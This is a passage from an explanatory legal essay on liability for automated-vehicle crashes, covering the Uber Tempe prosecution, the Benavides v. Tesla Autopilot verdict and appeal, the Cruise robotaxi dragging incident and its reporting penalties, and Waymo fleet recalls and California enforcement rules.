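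The prosecutor's office for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of the conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the case back for a decision on whether to charge Vasquez.

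Polk wrote in her letter that the decision rested on "all the evidence presented", but she did not list that evidence or explain how the law applied to it. Her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The only evidence she discussed was the video of the collision, which she thought probably did not show events accurately. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driving seat would or should have seen, which is relevant to Vasquez's guilt but has little to do with Uber's. The NTSB published its final report, which included its findings on Uber's safety practices, more than eight months after the letter.

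Polk may still have been right not to charge Uber. A prosecutor would have had to show a grossly unreasonable failure and attribute it to the company, but different people had probably chosen the braking rule, the staffing and the level of supervision, which is again the problem of many hands. Because Polk gave no reasons, her decision is a poor guide for other companies. They cannot tell whether she found Uber's conduct acceptable, found it bad but not criminal, or doubted that she could prove a case.

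Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, the Canadian radio station CKOM reported. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

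At the sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", LAist reported. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that Vasquez was "responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets". Mitchell was treating a safety driver much like any other driver. Because of the plea, no jury decided whether that was fair or how far Uber's choices reduced Vasquez's guilt.

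### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes the human closest to an automated system as a "moral crumple zone" when that person is blamed despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who all had to make sense of confusing machines in an emergency.

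Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the safety driver, although she did not choose the braking rule, switch off Volvo's system or remove the second employee. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Her inattention was also predictable, because people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop watching it (a problem discussed in a later section). The NTSB described her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency".

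Vasquez, however, had agreed to watch the road. Uber trained her for three weeks, paid her to monitor the car and banned phones in it. The pilots of Flight 447 were trying to save their aircraft, whereas Vasquez was probably watching a talent show. She could choose whether to use her phone, even though she had little control over the software.

Expecting Vasquez to have looked up sooner is reasonable in this case, even if it is easy to say after a crash, so the reply largely succeeds as a defence of charging her. It is much weaker as a defence of charging only her. Uber knew that its drivers used phones, had the recordings to catch them, and still removed the second employee from its test cars. Her promise to watch the road does not excuse the company for relying on it without checking. Elish's idea therefore describes the overall result better than it describes Vasquez's own conduct.

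The case would be harder if Vasquez's mind had wandered after an hour of uneventful driving while her phone was put away and her eyes were on the road. She would have broken no rule and might still have failed to notice Herzberg. Blaming her would then mean punishing her for a common human limitation, and the crumple zone argument would be very strong.

Uber paid the settlement, lost permission to test in Arizona and stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two employees in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes probably improved safety more than Vasquez's conviction, which encouraged other safety drivers to stay attentive but gave their employers little reason to help them do so.

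### How people divide blame between human and machine

Like prosecutors, other people also look first at the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who did the driving, and a secondary driver, who could override the first. The experimenters varied whether a human or a machine filled each role.

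The stories also varied in who made the mistake. In some, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly intervened and hit the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the secondary driver, whether human or machine. In others, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. In these stories, when a human and a machine shared the car, participants blamed the machine less than the human, whichever was the primary driver.

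Tempe belongs to the second group, in which the machine is the primary driver. The researchers concluded that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their software, and that national safety rules might be needed instead. Where each defendant owes only its own share of the damages, even a modest bias toward blaming the driver would be expensive for claimants, because an underinsured driver may never pay the part shifted from the manufacturer.

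A later experiment on a related question partly supports the finding. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, found that participants still blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash. This suggests that the public would blame the driver even in the harder version of Vasquez's case, in which the driver had little chance of preventing the crash.

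Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found the opposite bias. Their participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. Both results may hold, since people could judge a machine harshly when it fails alone and still excuse it when they can blame a careless human. But Liu and Du's finding makes it risky to claim that people always favor the machine.

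These participants all read short, invented stories, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence about what the company knew. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury assigned part of the fault to Tesla even though the driver had plainly been careless.

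## Benavides v. Tesla: fault shared between driver and manufacturer

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 62 mph. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

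McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system, so he was still responsible for watching the road. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," he told the emergency operator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami nevertheless assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla. Most of the claimants' case concerned how Tesla had designed and sold a system that depends on an attentive driver, and they had not identified a faulty line of code.

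### What the car detected

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida gave the fullest account of the crash in an order of 26 June 2025. The order determined which claims and experts the jury could hear and left the jury to decide whether Autopilot was defective.

Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed speed and distance, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Away from highways, the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while Autosteer kept working. Just over a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

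Near the junction, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert, but the reason it switched off was not recorded.

An earlier alarm might have given the driver time to stop. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the claimants, found that the car had detected the stop sign from 61 metres away. A reconstruction by Tesla's experts put the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign, so the car had roughly 103 metres in which to stop. At 62 mph, with a half-second delay before firm braking, it needed about 69 metres. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to look up and brake would have needed about 96 metres, roughly 7 metres less than the distance available.

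McGee had much more time than that. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed.

### The 23 lockouts

Autopilot checked that the driver was paying attention by measuring the small forces a hand puts on the steering wheel. If the driver ignored three warnings, Autopilot switched off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, or about one on each 100-mile commute.

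The lockouts barely inconvenienced the driver. He would pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and turn Autopilot on again, because the car treated this as a new drive. On average, he had Autopilot back within two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another.

These records count against both the driver and Tesla. They show that the driver ignored warnings for months, and that Tesla's cars were recording the misuse while the company's main sanction did almost nothing to stop it.

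### Use on the wrong roads

Tesla stated in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road has two lanes, sharp curves, cross traffic and pedestrians, so it was outside Autopilot's operational design domain, but Tesla let drivers switch the system on there. Cummings and the claimants' other main expert, forensic engineer Alan Moore, called this a design defect. They said Tesla should have used the car's location to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a technique known as geofencing.

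The NTSB had made a similar recommendation in 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, and General Motors already geofenced its Super Cruise system. Cummings also cited the manual's statement that Tesla labelled only barriers on or near freeways and highways for its vision system to recognise. A network trained on those labels would have had little chance to learn what the end of a rural road looks like.

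Tesla (2025) responded in a post-verdict motion that SAE's guidance leaves Level 2 drivers to decide when to use a feature. It said that of the more than 70 models offering driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing. Tesla argued that the Cadillac needed it because drivers could take their hands off the wheel, whereas Autopilot was a hands-on system that followed lane markings instead of a stored map. It added that restricting Autopilot to certain roads would have taken a safety feature away from careful drivers.

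The comparison with other manufacturers is a fair but incomplete answer, because a whole industry can adopt an unsafe design. Florida courts treat compliance with industry standards as evidence, but not proof, that a product is sound. The point about maps is weaker. The car had limited McGee's cruise control to 45 mph because it had detected that he was not on a highway, so it already had the information it needed to block Autosteer. Bloom also noted that Tesla blocked Autosteer when a door was open or a seat belt unfastened, so in those cases, at least, the company did not leave safety to the driver's judgement.

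### Checking hands instead of eyes

For at least 20 seconds before the crash, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel. Tesla argued that its driver monitoring therefore had nothing to do with the crash, since there was no reason to warn a driver who was holding the wheel. Cummings argued that this was the defect, because McGee met the sensor's requirement while looking at the floor. Her argument seems stronger, because the NTSB had already called wheel force a "poor surrogate" for attention, and a camera facing the driver could have detected that McGee was looking down. Tesla replied that only four models had such a camera in 2019.

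Moore argued that the lockouts were too short. He proposed that each strikeout disable Autopilot for a week, which would have kept it off for the rest of McGee's last drive. Tesla objected that longer bans would have changed when every later strikeout happened, so nobody could know whether a ban would have been in effect that night. Bloom answered that McGee would either have driven more carefully to keep Autopilot or have kept losing it, and that either would have made the crash less likely.

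That reasoning is sensible, but Moore's evidence about how drivers respond to bans was thin. It came largely from conversations with Tesla owners, and he had kept no names or dates. Bloom let the jury hear it anyway, partly because Tesla had since introduced a similar suspension.

### Detecting an obstacle without braking

Tesla's defence was strongest on why the car detected a pedestrian and kept going, though that sounds damning. Tesla said that in 2019 its automatic emergency braking responded only to the back of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that a system that also reacted to objects beside the road would have caused more false braking. It said the detections came from a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could not steer or brake.

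Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested 2019 models from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo, including runs at about 60 mph, at night, towards the side of a parked vehicle. Tesla said even the best cars of that year could not have avoided the crash. The claimants objected that Harrington had left the test cars' driver assistance switched off. Tesla replied that this matched the crash, because McGee had overridden Autopilot with the accelerator. Both sides accepted that Autopilot stayed on when the pedal was pressed up to 20%, and that McGee had not pressed it further. They disagreed about whether Autopilot could still brake then, and Bloom left that question to the jury.

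The claimants would have struggled with this theory under the risk-utility test, because Cummings could not say how Tesla should have designed the braking. But Florida law also allows a claimant to rely on the consumer-expectation test alone, which requires no alternative design. Tesla's publicity counted against the company under that test. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that the radar would detect any dense object in the car's path and brake for it, even an alien spaceship. An ordinary buyer might have believed him, although an engineer would have known better.

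### Warnings nobody had to read

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers about a danger as obvious as not watching the road. McGee had admitted that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job.

Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead that of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which might not be obvious to someone who had bought a feature with that name. McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, but even a small minority of drivers can cause a lot of crashes.

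Messages on the car's screen told drivers to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom held that these were closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention injury or death. The owner's manual mentioned both, over several pages, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, failure to read a warning normally defeats a claim that it was inadequate, since a better warning in the same place would also have gone unread. This rule does not apply when the manufacturer is to blame for the failure to read. Cummings said that drivers had difficulty finding the electronic manual on the touchscreen, so Bloom sent the claim to the jury.

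### Would McGee have crashed anyway?

All of these theories depended on showing that a different design or warning would probably have changed what McGee did. Tesla called him the sole cause of the crash. Moore and Cummings conceded that people reach for phones in cars without Autopilot, that other drivers run the same stop sign, and that McGee might have crashed in any car.

Florida law doesn't require certainty, however. The claimants had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of the crash, and a crash can have more than one such cause. Their best argument was that Autosteer removed a strong reason to look up, because in an ordinary car a driver who looks at the floor soon starts to drift out of the lane. This is plausible, and McGee's long record of warnings supports it. But even a very short look away from the road can cause a crash, and nobody knows how long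 he would have searched for his phone without Autopilot. Assigning Tesla a minority of the fault seems a reasonable way to reflect that doubt.

Nothing suggests that lost skill contributed to the crash. McGee had owned the car for only three months and had braked for the same stop sign dozens of times. He was not watching the road, which better monitoring could have addressed, and he would have known how to stop if he had looked up.

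### The claims that fell

Bloom dismissed two claims before trial. One alleged a manufacturing defect, which required evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, and the claimants had none. They asked her to wait, arguing that nobody had settled whether errors in developing artificial intelligence count as manufacturing or design defects. She refused, which makes it hard in Florida to treat a badly trained network as a manufacturing defect when every car has the same weights.

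The claim for negligent misrepresentation failed because the injured people, who were standing beside a parked car, had not relied on anything Tesla said. The claimants argued that McGee's reliance should be enough, but Florida law requires reliance by the person who sues. McGee also said that Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy.

The jury still heard evidence of Tesla's marketing under the design-defect claim, because Musk's statements and a Tesla commercial were relevant to what an ordinary consumer would expect and to whether the danger was obvious. A caption in the commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Neither question depends on what McGee had heard, so misleading publicity can contribute to a company's liability for a design defect even when the victims never heard it.

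The remaining case concerned the human's role in a Level 2 system. Autosteer had steered, the sensor had detected McGee's hands, and the lockouts had ended when he restarted the drive, all as Tesla intended. However, Cummings said that the car had malfunctioned by not braking, though she could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. Even if the claimants lost the argument about braking, they could still win on where Tesla allowed Autopilot to be used or how it monitored drivers.

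### How the jury's figures became $243 million

The jury valued the losses at $129 million: $59 million for Benavides Leon's family and $70 million for Angulo. This was $20 million more than their lawyers had requested. Under comparative fault, Tesla owed only its own share:

$129,000,000 × 33% = $42,570,000

The remaining $86.43 million was McGee's share, and Florida does not make one defendant cover another's. McGee had already settled with the claimants.

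The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $242.57 million. Punitive damages punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, and in a Florida case against a car manufacturer they require a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom had let the jury consider them because the NTSB had warned Tesla, other evidence suggested that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot, and the company had chosen not to.

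Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". The statute doesn't specify whether those compensatory damages are the full loss or only the part the defendant must pay. In Benavides, the choice between these readings changes the punitive award by $72 million.

| Basis for punitive damages | Punitive damages | Total for Tesla to pay |
|---|---|---|
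| The jury's award | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times the full $129 million | $200 million, because the cap would be $387 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's $42.57 million share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share, the most that Tesla says the US Constitution allows | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None | $0 | $42.57 million |

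Tesla bases the punitive damages cap on its own share of the compensatory damages. It argues that a claimant is "awarded" only what the final judgment orders. In its example, a defendant who is 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensatory damages but could face $900,000 in punitive damages if the cap were based on the full loss. Tesla also cites a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the reduced award, although the court did not decide how the cap works.

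A reasonable argument for the other reading is that a cap based on the defendant's share lowers a manufacturer's maximum punitive damages whenever the driver was especially careless, even though the manufacturer behaved no better. If the jury had put 50% of the fault on Tesla because McGee had been less reckless, the cap would have risen to $193.5 million, even though the car was the same.

### The refusal and the appeal

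Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Tesla's motion suggests that the $200 million in punitive damages is the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Federal courts hearing claims under state law are supposed to follow the state's courts. In February 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, finding that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because it was at an earlier stage and its record contained no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. Tesla says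 the two records are materially identical. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees with Tesla, it could overturn the punitive damages and leave the finding of 33% fault in place.

The handling of the crash data is another weak point. The claimants' lawyers told the jury that Tesla had hidden or deleted data from McGee's car, which a forensic expert later recovered. Tesla denies a cover-up and says that Bloom found no bad faith and ruled the matter irrelevant to punitive damages. Days after the verdict, Cummings, who had testified for the claimants, said on a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla attached the transcript to its motion. Her guess doesn't prove what the jurors were thinking, but it is awkward for the claimants.

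Tesla also argues that it should get a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury lacked enough evidence. Under that rule, the weak theory about braking could lead to a new trial even though the jury might have based its verdict on the stronger theories about roads and monitoring.

On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a joint brief supporting Tesla, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which relayed an article by the electric-car site Electrek. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply Florida's cap. The request for a cut makes sense only if the cap is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, as Tesla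 proposes, because a cap based on the full $129 million would leave the punitive award unchanged.

The brief caused a political row. About three weeks before it was filed, a fundraising committee for Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accepted $25,000 from a political committee linked to the Southern Group, a firm that lobbies for Tesla. Jason Garcia, the journalist who first reported the timing, cautioned that the firm has many clients and that nobody could tie the donation to Tesla.

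The appeal was still pending that July. Any decision by the Eleventh Circuit will carry more weight than the verdict, because jury verdicts and trial judges' rulings do not bind other courts.

The concern about innovation, which Marchant and Lindor share, is somewhat persuasive for features that only add protection, such as emergency braking. It is less persuasive for a convenience feature that steers the car and gives drivers a reason to look away. Making Tesla pay for letting people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads mainly encourages it to prevent that use.

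Florida Senate Bill 1616, sponsored by Senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in specified circumstances. It died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026. Leek could reintroduce it in a later session, and 快科技 reports that he is in line to become Senate president after the 2030 election.

### Two juries that sided with Tesla

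Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a kerb on a Los Angeles city street and the airbag broke her jaw. In the second, *Molander v. Tesla*, Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were badly hurt.

| | Hsu | Molander | Benavides |
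|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The driver | The passengers and the driver's estate | An injured bystander and the family of another |
| Main complaint | Autopilot and the airbag failed | The car steered itself off the road | Tesla let drivers misuse Autopilot and warned them badly |
| Was Autopilot on? | Yes | Disputed | Yes, at least for steering |
| Tesla's main defence | It had warned drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets | The driver had been drinking, and the car had no defect | The driver was reckless and overrode the system |
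| Result | No liability | No liability, by nine votes to three | 33% of the fault |

Hsu had not followed the manual's instructions on where to use Autopilot, and jurors said afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers clearly. That defence works well against a driver who received the warning, but it is less persuasive against two people standing by the roadside, who had not agreed to anything and could not have read the manual.

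The Molander passengers were not at fault either, so sympathy for innocent victims can't fully explain the different outcomes. Their claim was much closer to alleging a bug, because they had to persuade the jury that the car had turned off the road by itself, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on. The Benavides claimants had logs showing that Autopilot was on, along with a detailed record of McGee's misuse.

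The later jury also had evidence that did not exist in 2023. NHTSA concluded in 2024 that Autopilot had a great deal of control over the car but only weak checks on drivers, and that its name could lead people to trust it too much. Tesla had recalled its cars in December 2023 to strengthen those checks, but the recall did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

Three verdicts from different courts are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that claimants have a better chance when they challenge what the system allowed the driver to do than when they must prove that it malfunctioned.

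### Settlements since the verdict

Tesla has since settled other cases before they reached a jury. In June 2026 it settled a claim over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, its more capable driver assistance system, according to IT之家. In September it settled a case over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine on a California motorway in 2023 with Autopilot on. The terms are confidential. The headline of Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) suggests that Tesla may have been avoiding a costly verdict.

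The Mendoza case would have tested Tesla's marketing more directly than *Benavides* did. Mendoza owned a Tesla, so his family could argue that the company had misled him, which the bystanders in *Benavides* could not. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the claim that Tesla had concealed facts but let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. He considered the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the family to rely on Musk's public statements. Because the case settled, no jury will decide whether those statements amounted to fraud.

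A more recent crash in Texas shows how much the result in *Benavides* depended on its facts. A Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. In *Benavides*, McGee had pressed his no more than a fifth of the way, and his car kept steering itself. Tesla's argument that the driver was telling the car to go would be much harder to rebut in the Texas case.

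## Driverless taxis: liability when there is no driver

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company. The Nissan's driver fled. Vasquez in Tempe and McGee in Key Largo were in the driving seat and shared the blame for their crashes, but the Cruise taxi was empty.

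### How the taxi misread the collision

Philip Koopman, who had testified about Toyota's software in *Bookout*, reconstructed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. In his account, the pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her there, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi's camera recorded the first impact, but the taxi kept its speed.

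She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have prevented the collision. The software sent the brake command about half a second later, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay still after others. The software classified this collision as a side impact and started a pull-over, so the taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout. The taxi stopped early only because the software detected a wheel slipping, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

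Cruise's investigators found no hardware or software failure, but only in the narrow sense that the system ran as designed. The system misperceived the impact and misclassified it, and a gap in the specification let the car move after hitting someone, before anybody had checked. The investigators also accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the software. The company estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 800 years to drive even 10 million miles. If each of the 950 taxis drove 50,000 miles a year (an assumed figure), the fleet would cover 47.5 million miles a year and have, on average, between one such collision every two years and nearly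 five a year.

### Penalties for incomplete reports

The morning after the crash, Cruise employees met NHTSA by video call and tried to play a recording, but technical difficulties kept the part showing the dragging from playing. They sent the full recording later that day. The written report omitted the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

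| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Two crash reports omitted the dragging |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false record intended to influence an investigation |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | $112,500 | Cruise withheld information for 15 days |

Cruise had offered to pay the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000. The CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay the daily maximum of $7,500 for all 15 days, and eventually imposed that fine, a total of $112,500 (Carrier Management, 2024). The federal criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. Prosecutors noted that the employees responsible had left the company.

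All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials, not for how its taxi drove. That priority is defensible, because regulators cannot investigate a crash that a company has not properly reported to them. The largest known payment for the driving itself was therefore a private settlement. Cruise settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to an unnamed source whose account Fortune (2024) said it had verified.

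The settlement left several questions of fault unanswered. The pedestrian had crossed against the signal, and the Nissan's driver had hit her first. Under California law, each defendant is liable for all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of pain and suffering. A trial would therefore have had to determine which injuries came from the Nissan, which from the first impact with the taxi and which from the dragging.

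California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both public safety and the missing information. This was a heavier sanction than the penalties and the settlement. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* points out that those were trivial compared with the more than $10 billion Cruise had already lost. General Motors later closed the taxi service.

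### What federal and state authorities do

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle, and the states regulate driving and decide who pays for harm. NHTSA sets safety standards, collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. It also cannot order compensation for an injured person.

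States issue permits, enforce traffic laws and run most of the tort system, which covers negligence and product liability claims. Congress has passed no liability statute for driverless cars, so claims proceed under ordinary state law, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an overview by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would leave that division mostly intact. It would require manufacturers to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and would update federal standards for vehicles designed to operate without a driver. It would override conflicting state bans on making such vehicles, but would not stop injured people from suing a company that had met the federal rules. The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 and was before the Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2026. A rival Senate proposal, the Stay in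 Your Lane Act, focuses more on limiting where automated systems may operate.

Manufacturers have a strong reason to care about the wording of a federal law, because if it overrides state liability claims, approval by a regulator can become a complete defence in court. Tray Gober, an Austin lawyer who represents injured people, told FreightWaves in *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* that companies often know more about a product's dangers than the government did when the product reached the market. That is a good reason to decide liability separately from regulatory approval. The Toyota case supports this, since NASA's engineers never received the monitor chip's code.

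### One bug in thousands of cars

Every car in a driverless fleet can make the same mistake in the same place, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. On 19 April 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area five times. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026).

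If seven drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a set of cones, the chance that all seven misread them is one in 100 trillion. Seven cars with the same software aren't independent, so if one misreads the cones, the others probably will too.

Waymo's recalls since 2025 cover most or all of its fleet at the time.

| Report | Systems | Fault | State of the fix when reported or soon after |
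|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | Newer software in use since November 2024 |
| December 2025 | Over 3,000 | Moving off while a school bus still had its red lights flashing | All cars already updated |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater | Interim limits only |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | Update began on 16 June |
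| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Final fix still in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Update completed on 6 November |

In an ordinary recall, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and writes to owners asking them to take their cars to a dealer, which many never do. A driverless taxi company usually owns all its cars, so it can update the whole fleet's software itself and has no other owners to notify. Waymo had already updated every affected car by the time it filed its school-bus recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Such a recall serves more to acknowledge a defect publicly than to get cars repaired.

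If a permanent fix isn't ready, the company can temporarily narrow the operational design domain. After the flood in April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report once that fix was ready.

A quick software update may not fix the problem. Waymo said it had finished the school-bus fix in November 2025, but most of the violations that NHTSA is examining happened later. On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded one car stopping briefly, then driving on while a student was crossing.

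The construction-zone fix has a similar history. Waymo began updating its cars in June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall entry. At least eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. They suggest that Waymo had not found the full problem, but they do not prove that the June update did nothing, because they involved two generations of the driving system and the June recall had covered only the older one.

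It is also unclear whether the interim update that followed worked. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, takes the recall notice to mean that three more cars entered a coned-off stretch a few days after the update of 6 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an incident with three cars to 5 November, the day before the update. If both accounts describe the same incident, it is not evidence against the update.

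The earlier failures are useful evidence for someone injured later. After seven cars have driven through the same kind of cones, the operator can hardly claim that the eighth incident was unforeseeable. In *Benavides*, prior warnings to Tesla helped make punitive damages possible. Waymo has a better defense than Tesla did because it reported the faults and tried to fix them, but a company would lose much of that advantage if it kept running the cars after learning that a fix had failed.

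Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane incidents. But according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall over hand signals came after a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

### Tickets, fines and permits in California

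Police normally give traffic tickets to the driver, so an officer in California who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn used to have nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer or operator.

The DMV can consider these notices when it decides on permits, so they carry more weight than an ordinary $300 ticket, which would be trivial for a company the size of Waymo. A hundred notices for the same illegal turn would be evidence of a bug, and the DMV could respond by restricting the whole fleet. The law also requires a hotline for emergency services and two-way voice contact with remote staff, and operators must be able to direct cars away from an area within two minutes of an official request.

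In October 2026, California also introduced penalties for companies whose driverless taxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*). The threshold may encourage companies to employ enough people to retrieve stranded cars. But 30 minutes is a long delay for an ambulance, and the threshold gives companies no reason to clear a car in five minutes instead of 25.

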